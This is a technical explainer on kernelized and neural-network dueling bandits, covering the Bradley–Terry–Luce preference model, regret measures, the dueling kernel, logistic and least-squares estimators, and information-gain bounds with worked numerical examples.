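# Kernelized and neural-network dueling bandits

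## Dueling bandits with a hidden nonlinear utility

In a dueling bandit problem, a learner searches for the best of many options without seeing a score for any of them. In each round it shows a person two options, such as search rankings, room temperatures or chatbot replies, and observes only which one the person prefers. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must choose between playing one that has paid well so far and trying others that might be better. A dueling bandit learner faces the same dilemma with less information, because each round gives it a single bit instead of a numerical payout.

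People are much better at reporting which of two things they prefer than at judging absolute magnitudes, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, so a comparison is often the only reliable feedback they can give. Yue and Joachims (2009) posed the dueling bandits problem with search engines in mind, in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. Clicks don't measure how much a page of results is worth to its reader, but if the engine mixes the results of two rankings on one page, they show which ranking readers prefer.

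### The duel and the answer

In each query, called a duel, the learner picks options x and x' and receives a binary answer, 1 if the person prefers x and 0 if the person prefers x'. Sometimes the learner sees a context before choosing. In *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024) have in mind an application to language models, where the context is a prompt and the two options are responses to it. The formulas below omit the context because it only adds one more argument to the functions.

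Behind the answers stands a hidden utility f, a function that gives each option its value. The Bradley–Terry–Luce (BTL) model assumes that x beats x' with probability

P(x ≻ x') = s(f(x) − f(x')), where s(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The function s is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A utility gap of 0 gives a win rate of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. Small gaps take many duels to detect. At a gap of 0.1, the better option wins 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 repetitions of the same duel before its lead is twice the standard error.

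Adding a constant to f changes no win rate, so the answers reveal only differences in utility. They do determine the scale of f, since doubling f raises a 73% win rate to 88%. The model also rules out circular preferences, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Real answers may well contain such cycles, and *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* drops the single hidden utility for that reason.

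### Four ways to count the loss

Let x* be the option with the highest utility. Regret is the utility the learner loses by not choosing x*, and it can be measured in more than one way because each duel involves two options. Suppose three options A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and the learner compares B with C.

| Measure | Formula | B against C |
|---|---|---|
| Average regret | f(x*) − [f(x) + f(x')]/2 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
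| Weak regret | f(x*) − max{f(x), f(x')} | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Dueling regret | [P(x* ≻ x) + P(x* ≻ x') − 1]/2 | (0.731 + 0.881 − 1)/2 = 0.306 |
| Simple regret | f(x*) − f(x̂), where x̂ is the final recommendation | 1 if the learner recommends B, 0 if it recommends A |

Average regret measures the shortfall in utility, while dueling regret measures it in win probability. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so dueling regret is at most a quarter of average regret (here 0.375). When utilities are bounded, the slope also has a positive minimum, so average regret is at most a constant multiple of dueling regret. A bound on either regret then implies a bound on the other, up to a constant factor.

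The choice among the remaining measures matters more. Average regret falls to zero only when x* duels itself, and by then, as Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) observe in their survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, the learner has stopped gathering information. Weak regret lets the learner keep a good option in one slot and try anything in the other. It never exceeds average regret, so a bound on average regret covers both. Simple regret depends only on the option recommended after the duels. Average regret suits a search engine, because both rankings in a duel affect its users. Simple regret better suits a laboratory that pays annotators to compare draft replies, since a bad draft in a duel costs no more than a good one.

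Most theorems nevertheless bound R(T), the sum of the average regrets over T duels. The goal is to show that R(T) grows sublinearly, meaning that R(T)/T goes to zero. The individual losses are never negative, so they cannot cancel. A learner that kept losing at least 0.1 in one duel out of ten would have regret of at least 0.01T, which is linear. Sublinear regret rules this out for every size of loss and every fixed fraction of duels, so eventually both members of the pair must be close to optimal in nearly all duels. If R(T) is 10√T, for instance, the mean loss is 0.1 per duel over the first 10,000 duels and 0.01 over the first million. To make a recommendation, the learner can draw one of its past duels at random and toss a coin to choose between the two members. The expected simple regret of that recommendation is exactly R(T)/T.

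### Where a linear utility fails

With a handful of options, the learner can estimate a win rate for every pair. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) studied this finite case. Estimating each pair separately does not work for thousands of options or a continuous range, because the learner cannot apply what it learns about one option to similar ones. The usual remedy is to assume a form for f. The simplest is linear, a weighted sum of the option's features.

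Let x be a room temperature between 17 and 25 °C, with utility f(x) = −(x − 21)²/4. A room at 21 degrees then beats a room at 17 in 98% of duels, and beats a room at 25 just as often. No linear utility wx can reproduce this, because a positive w ranks 25 above 21 and a negative w ranks 17 above 21. Given equal numbers of duels from the two sides, the best fit is w = 0, which predicts a coin toss for duels that go 98 to 2. More data will not help, because the model can only be linear. A learner that acts on a nonzero w ends up at one end of the range and loses 4 units of utility per duel for as long as it runs.

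Adding x² as a second feature fixes the example, since f equals 10.5x − 0.25x² up to a constant and is therefore linear in (x, x²). This fix requires knowing that the square is missing, and nobody knows which features are missing for a utility over texts or molecules. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) therefore see limited practical appeal in linear methods.

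### Kernels and the norm bound

Kernels supply the missing features without anyone having to list them. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) describes a kernel k(x, x') as a function that returns the similarity of its two inputs. For any finite set of inputs, the matrix of kernel values must be positive semidefinite, which allows it to serve as a covariance matrix. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, k(x, x') = exp(−|x − x'|²/γ²), where the bandwidth γ sets the distance over which similarity fades. With γ = 2 degrees, the similarity of 21 and 22 is 0.78 and that of 21 and 25 is 0.02. Under mild conditions a kernel is also an inner product of features, possibly infinitely many, so a kernel utility is still linear in those features.

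Every kernel has exactly one reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. Its members are weighted sums of bumps, f(x) = c₁k(x, x₁) + … + cₙk(x, xₙ), and the limits of such sums. Each member has a norm ‖f‖, whose square is the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i, j. The norm grows with the function's size and roughness. For example, the smoothest function with value +1 at one temperature and −1 at another has norm 1.4 if the temperatures are 17 and 25. The norm rises to 3.0 if they are 21 and 22, because the function must change just as much within one degree, and to 5.7 if they are half a degree apart.

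The theorems assume that the utility f lies in the RKHS of a known kernel k and has norm at most B. If the kernel is scaled so that k(x, x) ≤ 1, then |f(x)| is at most B, and the utilities of any two options differ by at most 2B. The norm bound also limits how sharply utility can change between similar options, which lets a learner generalise from one duel to others.

Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, call this assumption very general because the functions in the RKHS of a common kernel can approximate almost any continuous function. That is true, but the approximation may need an enormous norm, and the bounds get worse as B grows. Ben Yahmed and colleagues say that assuming a kernel utility, like assuming a linear one, may prove too restrictive. The learner also isn't given B. The regret analysis of Xu and colleagues requires only that some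 finite B exists, and in practice they suggest doubling the working value whenever the observed answers look too unlikely under the fitted utility. This is sensible, but a learner that starts with too small a B will at first have intervals that are too narrow.

### Predictions and error bars from numerical scores

Before turning to binary answers it helps to see what a kernel learner does with ordinary numbers. Suppose that it observes scores oᵢ = f(xᵢ) + noise at inputs x₁, …, xₜ. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, with the kernel as covariance. If the learner treats f as a draw from such a process with mean zero, and conditions on the scores, it obtains a posterior mean and variance for every input x:

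mean(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹o

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x)

Here o is the list of scores, k(x) lists the similarities between x and the inputs tried so far, K is the table of similarities among those inputs, and λ is the noise variance. The mean is a weighted sum of past scores, with more weight on scores from inputs similar to x. The variance is k(x, x) minus the reduction due to the data.

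Suppose the learner has one observation, a person's score of 2 for a room at 21 degrees, with γ = 2 and λ = 0.25. At 21 degrees, the posterior mean is 1.6 and the standard deviation has dropped from 1 to 0.45. One degree away, the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.72. At 25 degrees, the mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation is still practically 1, because the observation gives almost no information there. The variance formula does not include the scores, so a learner can calculate how much a question would narrow its error bars before anyone answers it. This is the technical basis for choosing queries by uncertainty.

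Kanagawa and colleagues explain why the formulas still apply if a person's taste is not a random draw from a prior. The posterior mean is identical to the estimate from kernel ridge regression, which looks for a smooth RKHS function close to the data and uses no prior. When the scores are free of noise, σ(x) is the largest error that the smoothest fit can make at x if the true function has norm 1, so for a function of norm at most B the error is at most Bσ(x). With noise the multiplier has to be larger, but the interval is still an estimate plus or minus a multiple of σ(x).

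The two starting assumptions are not equivalent. When the RKHS has infinite dimension, a draw from a Gaussian process lies outside the RKHS of its own kernel with probability one, because draws are slightly rougher than the functions in that space. Most regret theorems for duels use the second assumption, a fixed unknown f with a bounded RKHS norm.

With duels, the learner has no list of scores to use for o, and Kayal and colleagues point out that the prediction no longer has a closed formula. The learner has to fit f by maximising the likelihood of the wins and losses, using a kernel on pairs of options rather than single ones.

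### From preference learning to regret proofs

The statistical model is older than the dueling bandit problem. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, placed a Gaussian process prior on a hidden utility and learned it from a fixed set of comparisons. Their answer model adds normal noise to each utility before comparing them, so the probability of preferring one item follows a curve very similar to the sigmoid in the difference between the utilities. They found the most probable utility values by convex optimisation and fitted a normal distribution around them (the Laplace approximation). They suggested choosing the next comparison by its expected information gain as future work.

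In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, González, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied how to choose queries. They modelled the win probability of every pair with a Gaussian process and ranked options by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent. They proposed three rules for choosing a duel. The first only explores, the second seeks the largest expected improvement in the best option's score, and the third, dueling Thompson sampling, acts on a random draw from the model. They also described a problem with pure exploration that is relevant to every later method. Two equally good options split the answers 50–50 however often they are compared, so a rule that selects the least predictable answer may repeat the same useless duel forever. This randomness in the answers is called aleatoric uncertainty. González and colleagues instead used the variance of the win probability itself,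 which reflects epistemic uncertainty, the kind that shrinks as data arrive.

Other rules followed, including *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which chooses a pair by the expected utility of its better member. This rule is optimal for a learner with one query left if the answers contain no noise. None of these rules had a bound on cumulative regret over a continuous range of options.

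Proofs already existed for narrower settings. In 2009, Yue and Joachims showed that regret grows no faster than T^(3/4) if the utility is strictly concave (shaped like a single dome). Their algorithm compares the current option with a neighbour in a random direction and moves if the neighbour wins, so it can get stuck on a lower peak if the utility has several. Later work covered linear utilities. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups proved results for kernels, but they treated the binary answers as noisy numerical scores. According to Pásztor and colleagues, this approach required assuming that both the win probability and the utility lie in an RKHS, and it used data inefficiently.

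In 2024, Xu and colleagues and, concurrently, Pásztor and colleagues proved the first regret bounds for RKHS utilities under the BTL model, whose likelihood suits binary answers. A year later, Kayal and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons needed to find a near-optimal option is of the same order as the number of numerical scores needed. These proofs do not settle which algorithm to use, however. On 30 utilities sampled from a Gaussian process, Xu and colleagues found that qEUBO had more than 2.5 times the cumulative regret of their own algorithm but reported a slightly better final option. Their algorithm reported a better option than qEUBO only when they changed how it chose which option to report.

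Developers of language models collect human comparisons to train reward models, which are networks that score a model's responses. Each comparison costs money, and the bandit theorems suggest that developers could buy fewer by asking about the pairs whose utility difference is most uncertain. But the theorems assume a fixed kernel, a known answer model and a bounded norm, whereas a reward model is a large network whose features change as it trains. It is not yet known whether the bounds still give a good reason to choose human queries by uncertainty for such a network.

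## The dueling kernel for predicting utility differences

Because duels reveal only differences in utility, a learner needs predictions and error bars for f(x) − f(x'). Separate error bars for f(x) and f(x') are not enough. Suppose three options lie at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with the squared-exponential kernel k(x, x') = exp(−|x − x'|²/2), which has a length scale of 1 (γ = √2 in the earlier notation). Before any duels, the utility of option 0 has variance 1. No matter how many duels compare these options, that variance stays above 0.56, because adding the same constant to every utility leaves the differences unchanged. The variance of each difference can still go to zero.

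### From options to pairs

Let φ(x) be the list of features behind the kernel, so that k(x, x') = φ(x)·φ(x') and a utility in the RKHS is a weighted sum θ·φ(x). Then

f(x) − f(x') = θ·[φ(x) − φ(x')].

The utility difference is linear in the feature difference φ(x) − φ(x'), with the same weights θ as the utility itself. In *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023), the learner in a duel observes a signal that depends on this difference but earns a reward that depends on the sum φ(x) + φ(x').

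Taking the inner product of two feature differences gives a kernel on pairs:

k_D((x₁, x₁'), (x₂, x₂')) = [φ(x₁) − φ(x₁')]·[φ(x₂) − φ(x₂')]
= k(x₁, x₂) + k(x₁', x₂') − k(x₁, x₂') − k(x₁', x₂).

Pásztor and colleagues call it the dueling kernel. The same four terms already appear, without the name, in Kirschner and Krause (2021), *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits*. Computing k_D takes only four evaluations of k, so the learner never has to write down the features. If f were a draw from a Gaussian process with covariance k, k_D would be the covariance between two utility differences. Swapping the options in one pair flips the sign of k_D, so the predicted difference also changes sign, and the predicted win rates of x over x' and of x' over x add to 1.

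For the pairs (0, 2) and (0, 1), the dueling kernel is 1 + 0.607 − 0.607 − 0.135 = 0.865. This is positive, so evidence that option 0 is better than option 1 is also evidence that it is better than option 2.

### Does the norm bound carry over?

The difference function is h(x, x') = f(x) − f(x'). The theorems assume that f has norm at most B, but the learner fits h, so the proofs need a bound on the norm of h under the dueling kernel. Pásztor and colleagues prove that the two norms are equal if the kernel's eigenfunctions, the basis functions into which it decomposes, all have mean zero over the domain. Every function in the RKHS then averages to zero, so no two of them differ by a constant, and each h comes from exactly one f. The condition fixes the additive constant in f that the answers don't determine, and it doesn't affect which option is best.

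Pásztor and colleagues also say, too broadly, that the condition holds automatically on symmetric domains for kernels that depend only on the displacement between two inputs, because their eigenfunctions are periodic waves. On a circle, for example, the constant function, a wave of frequency zero, is an eigenfunction of such a kernel. Its mean is not zero, so a kernel that gives it any weight violates the condition.

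The regret proofs need only that the norm of the difference function h is at most the norm of the utility f. This holds for any kernel, because the norm of h is the smallest norm of any utility with the same differences. A bound B on the norm of f is therefore also valid for h, though it may be loose. For example, if the domain consists of just the options 0, 1 and 2, a utility of 1 at all three has norm 1.33, while its difference function is zero and has norm 0.

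Under the zero-mean condition, the eigenvalues of the dueling kernel (the weights on its eigenfunctions) are twice those of k. Kayal and colleagues conclude that the information gain, the usual measure of learning difficulty, grows with the number of duels at the same rate for pairs as for single options.

### One coefficient per past duel

Let zᵢ = (xᵢ, xᵢ') be the i-th past duel and yᵢ its answer. The learner estimates h by minimising the regularized logistic loss

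L(h) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log s(h(zᵢ)) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − s(h(zᵢ)))] + (λ/2)‖h‖².

The sum is large when the estimate gives a low probability to the observed answers. The last term penalises large and rough functions, and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, a single win would push the estimated utility difference to infinity, since a higher predicted win rate always fits one win better.

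This is a search over an infinite-dimensional space, but the representer theorem reduces it to one number per duel. Split any candidate h into a combination of the functions k_D(·, zᵢ) and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The remainder is zero at every past duel, so it leaves the fit unchanged and only adds to the norm. The best h has no remainder:

ĥ(z) = α₁k_D(z, z₁) + … + αₜk_D(z, zₜ).

Its squared norm is αᵀKα, where K is the table of dueling-kernel values among the past duels, so the penalty is (λ/2)αᵀKα. Pásztor and colleagues, Kayal and colleagues, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues instead write (λ/2)‖α‖², which uses the sum of squared coefficients. The two penalties agree for every α only if K is the identity matrix. Implementations should use αᵀKα because it matches the loss above. If a learner repeats one duel n times and splits the duel's coefficient evenly among the n copies,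 the function and αᵀKα stay the same, but ‖α‖² shrinks by a factor of n.

Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a simple expression for the coefficients, and with it an estimate of the utility itself:

αᵢ = [yᵢ − s(ĥ(zᵢ))]/λ and f̂(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ[k(x, xᵢ) − k(x, xᵢ')].

Each duel adds a bump to the estimated utility around the winner and an equal dip around the loser. Their size is proportional to the probability that the fitted model gives to the opposite outcome, so an upset moves the estimate much more than an expected result does. The fitted model in turn depends on these sizes, so they have no closed-form solution, but the loss is convex and gradient descent finds its minimum.

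Suppose option 0 beats option 1 once, and λ = 1. The single coefficient is then 0.418, and the fitted model gives option 0 a 58.2% chance of beating option 1 again. It also gives option 0 a 58.9% chance of beating option 2, which has not been in any duel.

### The width

The width σ(z) is the estimated standard deviation of the utility difference for the pair z:

σ²(z) = k_D(z, z) − k_D(z)ᵀ(K + λκI)⁻¹k_D(z),

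where k_D(z) lists the dueling-kernel values between z and the past duels. The formula is the same as the one for numerical scores, apart from the new kernel and the factor κ. This is the curvature constant, the largest value of one over the sigmoid's slope across all possible pairs. A binary answer is worth less where the sigmoid is flat. Between equally good options the slope is 1/4, and one answer is worth as much as a numerical reading of the difference with noise variance 4λ. At a utility gap of 5, where the better option almost always wins, the noise variance is about 150λ. The formula plays safe by giving every duel the largest noise variance, λκ.

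The table shows the effect of option 0's single win over option 1, with λ = 1 and κ = 4, the smallest value κ can take.

| Pair | Prior variance | Covariance with (0, 1) | Variance after the duel | Predicted win rate of the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.787 | 0.787 | 0.658 | 58.2% |
| (0, 2) | 1.729 | 0.865 | 1.573 | 58.9% |
| (1, 2) | 0.787 | 0.078 | 0.786 | 50.8% |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

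The duel lowers the variance for (0, 2) by 0.156, more than the 0.129 reduction for the pair it compared. It barely changes the variance for (1, 2). If κ were 150 instead of 4, the variance for (0, 2) would fall only from 1.729 to 1.724.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues avoid this worst-case discount by weighting each past duel according to the sigmoid's slope at that duel's estimated utility difference. In the example, the estimated difference is 0.33, the noise variance is 4.11, and the variance for (0, 2) falls to 1.577, even if other pairs are so lopsided that κ is 150. However, the width now depends on the answers, so the learner can no longer calculate the exact effect of a duel in advance. In both versions, the learner multiplies the width by a confidence multiplier β to get an interval, and a separate proof is needed to show that the interval is valid.

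A pair of identical options always has zero width, because φ(x) − φ(x) = 0. The outcome of such a duel is a coin toss, but the learner already knows that the utility difference is zero. Ranking pairs by width therefore avoids the endless useless duels that González and colleagues described. Two different options that happen to be equally good start with a positive width, which shrinks each time they duel. Similar options start with a small width. For example, the prior variance for positions 0 and 0.1 is 0.01.

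### Fitting differences by least squares

The earlier regret proofs for kernels relied on ordinary least squares, which gives closed formulas but needs further assumptions. Kirschner and Krause assume that the learner receives a noisy numerical reading of f(x) − f(x'). They had in mind measuring devices with an unknown and changing offset, such as the gas detector of a free-electron laser, which needs readjusting as the signal grows. The learner measures two options in random order and subtracts one reading from the other, so that the offset cancels on average. With d as the list of measured differences, the estimate is

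f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹d,

where the i-th entry of k(x) is k(x, xᵢ) − k(x, xᵢ') and K is the same matrix as before. The noise must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, with a scale the learner knows. In return, the learner can use existing confidence bounds for regression, and κ drops out of the width.

Kirschner and Krause note that sub-Gaussian noise includes binary answers, although their method does not exploit how the noise of a binary answer varies from pair to pair. Kirschner and colleagues add that the utilities must be suitably bounded. Binary answers also require a stronger condition, that the win probability is linear in the utility difference rather than sigmoidal. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the average answer equals the utility difference only if the win probability is [1 + f(x) − f(x')]/2.

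Under the BTL model, least squares on binary (±1) answers can be wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose three options have utilities 0, 2 and 4. The average answer is 0.76 for each pair of neighbours and 0.96 for the outer pair. These averages cannot be differences of any utility function, because 0.76 + 0.76 is not 0.96. With equal numbers of duels on the three pairs, the best fit is 0.58, 0.58 and 1.15, and the last value is above 1, the largest possible average answer. The ranking is still correct in this example, but an interval that shrinks around the fitted values will eventually exclude the true average answers.

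Pásztor and colleagues compared several ways of estimating the utility in a simpler problem, in which each chosen option is compared with the same fixed reference option. They used the same optimistic selection rule with each estimate, on a test function with many local peaks, for 2,000 rounds and 20 random seeds. The kernelized logistic fit had the lowest regret. Kernelized least squares came closest, but its regret grew linearly at first. The two methods calculate their confidence widths in a similar way, which suggests that the difference in regret came from how they estimate the utility. A logistic model with a linear utility did worse than both, and its regret kept growing linearly.

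### Fitting Borda scores

Another way to use least squares is to compare every chosen option with a random opponent. The Borda score of x is the probability that x beats an option drawn uniformly from the domain. Xu, Joshi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Zeroth Order Non-convex optimization with Dueling-Choice Bandits* that each such duel gives an unbiased 0-or-1 estimate of this score. The learner can then use the ordinary kernel on single options and the closed-form formulas for numerical scores. This method ignores which opponent was drawn and treats the resulting variation as noise, whereas the dueling kernel uses both options in the pair.

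This helps only if the Borda score falls from its maximum roughly in proportion to the drop in utility. Xu, Joshi and colleagues assume constants L₁ and L₂ such that an option whose utility is Δ below the best has a Borda score between Δ/L₁ and L₂Δ below the best. Under the BTL model with bounded utilities, this holds with L₁ = κ and L₂ = 1/4. They call the assumption quite weak because individual comparisons may be inconsistent and may even form cycles. But it rules out some plausible cases. For example, if A beats both B and C 60% of the time and B always beats C, then B has a Borda score of 63% and A only 57% (counting a meeting with oneself as 50%), even though A beats each rival more often than not.

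When comparisons reflect the same utility the learner wants to maximise, the resulting bound on simple regret has the same form as for numerical scores. Xu, Joshi and colleagues also let the learner mix comparisons with direct measurements, using the comparisons to narrow the region worth measuring. On one of their test functions, this beat direct measurement alone except when a comparison cost as much as a measurement. The average regret per duel, however, never goes to zero, because one of the two options is always chosen at random.

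Least squares also requires the Borda function to have a bounded norm, which does not follow from the bound on f. Kayal and colleagues object that such strong assumptions effectively turn the problem back into ordinary optimisation from scores. Mehta, Neopane and colleagues (2023), in *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits*, state the assumption and concede that it is not ideal. They sampled 1,000 utilities in each of six settings and estimated the norms of f and the Borda function with the formula √(αᵀKα). The Borda function had the smaller norm at least 89% of the time in five settings, but only 16% of the time in the setting with a one-dimensional option and no context. Each estimate uses 1,000 points, and any function has a finite norm on finitely many points, so the estimates compare the sizes of the norms but do not establish that the Borda function belongs to the RKHS.

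Mehta and colleagues also doubt that random opponents would work for language models. A response drawn uniformly from all possible strings of text is likely to be gibberish, and a person's preference for a sensible reply over gibberish doesn't help much in choosing between two sensible replies.

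## Information gain as a measure of learning difficulty

How quickly a learner's regret falls depends on how quickly its widths shrink as duels accumulate, and that depends on the kernel. If the kernel treats most options as similar, one duel narrows many widths at once. If it treats them as unrelated, each duel narrows little more than its own. The information gain puts a number on this:

Γ(T) = max ½ log det(I + K/λ).

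The maximum is over all choices of T pairs, and K is the matrix of dueling-kernel values among the chosen pairs. Here λ denotes the entire noise variance in the width formula, which corresponds to the product λκ in the logistic fit.

The name comes from information theory. Suppose f is drawn from a Gaussian process and the learner receives numerical readings of T utility differences, with normal noise of variance λ. Entropy measures the uncertainty about the readings, and for a normal distribution with covariance Σ it equals ½ log det(2πeΣ). The readings have covariance K + λI for someone who doesn't know f, and λI for someone who does, because only the noise is left. The difference between the two entropies, ½ log det(I + K/λ), is the mutual information between the readings and f, or how much the readings reveal about f. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization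 in the Bandit Setting*, first used the maximum of this mutual information to bound the regret of a learner with numerical scores.

For the pair (0, 1) from the earlier example, with prior variance 0.787 and λ = 4, one duel yields 0.09 nats of information. Repeating it 100 times yields 1.51 nats in total, and 1,000 times only 2.64, because each duel leaves less uncertainty about the pair. By contrast, 100 duels between unrelated pairs with the same prior variance would yield 8.98 nats. For a typical kernel, Γ(T) grows at a rate between log T and T.

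For duels, Γ(T) measures how varied the queries can be under the kernel, which is all the regret proofs require. It is not literally the information in the answers, because a binary answer can carry at most one bit, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 0.80 nats for a pair with prior variance 4 when λ = 1.

### From widths to regret

Let σₜ be the width of the t-th pair just before its duel. Adding this duel to the table K multiplies the determinant of I + K/λ by 1 + σₜ²/λ, so the log-determinant splits into one contribution per duel:

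½ log det(I + K/λ) = ½ Σₜ log(1 + σₜ²/λ).

The next step compares each squared width with its contribution. If k(x, x) ≤ 1, a squared width is at most 4. The ratio of σ² to log(1 + σ²/λ) increases with σ², so it is largest at σ² = 4. Hence

σₜ² ≤ C log(1 + σₜ²/λ), where C = 4/log(1 + 4/λ).

For λ = 1 the constant C is 2.49, which Kirschner and Krause round up to 3. The contributions of T duels sum to at most Γ(T), so the squared widths sum to at most 2CΓ(T), as Pásztor and colleagues show. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality converts this into a bound on the sum of the widths themselves:

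Σₜ σₜ ≤ √(T Σₜ σₜ²) ≤ √(2C T Γ(T)).

Finally, suppose that the loss in each duel is at most cβσₜ, where β is the confidence multiplier and c a constant. Then

R(T) ≤ cβ √(2C T Γ(T)).

With λ = 4, for example, 2C is 11.5. If Γ(T) is 50 after 10,000 duels, the widths sum to at most about 2,400, or an average of 0.24 per duel.

Only the last step depends on how the learner picks its pairs, and a poor selection rule makes that step fail. For example, a learner that keeps dueling a bad option against itself has zero width in every duel but loses utility each time.

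If a learner always picks the widest pair, no pair can be wider than √(2CΓ(N)/N) after N duels, because widths never grow. Kayal and colleagues use this bound to discard poor options after each batch of duels. Srinivas and colleagues note that picking the widest candidate also collects at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the maximum information, although finding the best set of queries exactly is NP-hard. For a finite list of pairs, one can therefore easily estimate Γ(T) by running this rule before collecting any answers, since the widths don't depend on them. Γ(T) lies between the total information obtained and 1.58 times that total.

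The multiplier β may grow with Γ(T). If it grows only logarithmically with T, regret is of order √(TΓ(T)), up to logarithmic factors. *Efficient kernelized bandit algorithms via exploration distributions* (Hu, He and Sutherland, 2025) reports that no algorithm can beat this order for numerical scores and some kernels, including Matérn kernels. This is the best reason to regard Γ as a measure of difficulty and not just a by-product of one proof. When earlier answers influence later queries, the usual β grows like √Γ(T), which gives regret of order Γ(T)√T. Hu and colleagues trace the extra factor to the probability bounds that the proofs use for dependent observations. In higher dimensions, the resulting regret bound may exceed T, in which case it gives no useful guarantee.

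### Growth rates

Most of the theory concerns three kernels. The Matérn family has a smoothness parameter ν. A small ν allows rough functions, and as ν increases the kernel approaches the squared-exponential kernel. When the options fill a d-dimensional cube, information gain grows at the following rates, up to constant factors.

| Kernel | Growth of Γ(T) |
|---|---|
| Linear | d log T |
| Squared-exponential | (log T)^(d+1)/(log log T)^d |
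| Matérn with smoothness ν | T^(d/(2ν+d)) |

With d features, the T × T determinant equals a d × d determinant, whose logarithm is largest when the learner spreads its duels evenly over the d directions. This gives the linear rate, Γ(T) ≤ ½d log(1 + 4T/(λd)). *Contextual Causal Bayesian Optimisation* (2023) lists the same order for any fixed map to D features, which includes a linear utility on top of a frozen text embedding. The logarithm only helps once T is well above D. With 4,096 features, 10,000 duels and λ = 4, the bound on the average width is 1.7, while the largest possible width is 2.

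*Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov, 2026) derives the Matérn exponent from a similar count. A grid with about M points per side of the cube has about M^d points. A function of norm 1 that is zero at every grid point can reach only about M^(−ν) elsewhere. The learner thus faces about M^d unknown values plus a remainder, which adds at most about T·M^(−2ν) to the information. A finer grid raises the first term and lowers the second. The two are equal when M^(d+2ν) = T, where each is T^(d/(2ν+d)).

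Srinivas and colleagues had earlier proved a much weaker bound, with exponent d(d+1)/(2ν + d(d+1)). For ν = 2.5 and d = 5 this is 0.86, while the true value is 0.50. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, used the decay of the kernel's eigenvalues to obtain the right exponent, up to a logarithmic factor. Their proof assumes that a single bound holds for the absolute values of all the eigenfunctions. Janz and colleagues point out that, to their knowledge, nobody has verified this for either the Matérn or the squared-exponential kernel, and that some smooth kernels violate it. Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, avoided the assumption by working on a sphere, where the eigenfunctions are well understood, but still had an extra logarithmic factor for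 Matérn kernels. The grid argument removes that factor, and Janz and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds. The rates therefore hold, although the eigenvalue proof that many papers rely on when citing them is incomplete.

The derivation of the regret bound also applies to neural networks if the confidence width has the same form, as it does in *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024), though a network's information gain grows at its own rate.

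### Dimension and text embeddings

For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, the regret rate depends strongly on dimension. The rates in the last column of the table are based on regret of order √(TΓ(T)), without logarithmic factors.

| Dimension d | Exponent of Γ(T) | Exponent of the regret bound | Factor by which T must grow to halve the bound per duel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 16 |
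| 32 | 0.86 | 0.93 | about 28,500 |

The factor is 2 raised to the power 2 + d/ν, consistent with the number of duels that Kayal and colleagues derive for finding a near-optimal option. For a linear utility, it would be about 4 in any dimension.

Pásztor and colleagues and Kayal and colleagues both tested their algorithms on 275 restaurants, each represented by a 32-dimensional embedding of its Yelp reviews. A text embedding is the list of numbers by which a language model represents a text, and 32 dimensions is small for one. At 1,000 dimensions the exponent would be 0.995, and the guarantee would be practically no guarantee at all. Switching to a squared-exponential kernel, as Kayal and colleagues did, improves the rate only in theory. For d = 32 and T = 10,000, the formula in the first table gives about 10²¹, whereas Γ(T) can never exceed ½T log(1 + 4/λ), or about 3,500 for λ = 4. The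 rate describes growth as T goes to infinity with d fixed, and its hidden constant depends on d, so it can't be used to make predictions about a study of realistic size.

These rates assume that the options fill the cube, but real texts don't. Janz and colleagues note that removing options can only lower the information gain. The utility differences among 275 restaurants have at most 274 independent directions, so Γ(T) eventually grows only logarithmically. That alone doesn't help much. With a squared-exponential kernel and λ = 4, it limits the average width over 2,000 duels to 1.02, when the largest possible width is 1.41. The arrangement of the embeddings may help more. If they lie on a smooth five-dimensional surface, the exponent for ν = 2.5 should be 0.50, however many dimensions the embedding has. The widest-pair calculation can show whether a given collection of texts is arranged this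 way, without any human comparisons.

### Pairs instead of single options

Although a thousand options form about half a million pairs, learning from pairs is not much harder than learning from single options, because all the pairs depend on the same utility f.

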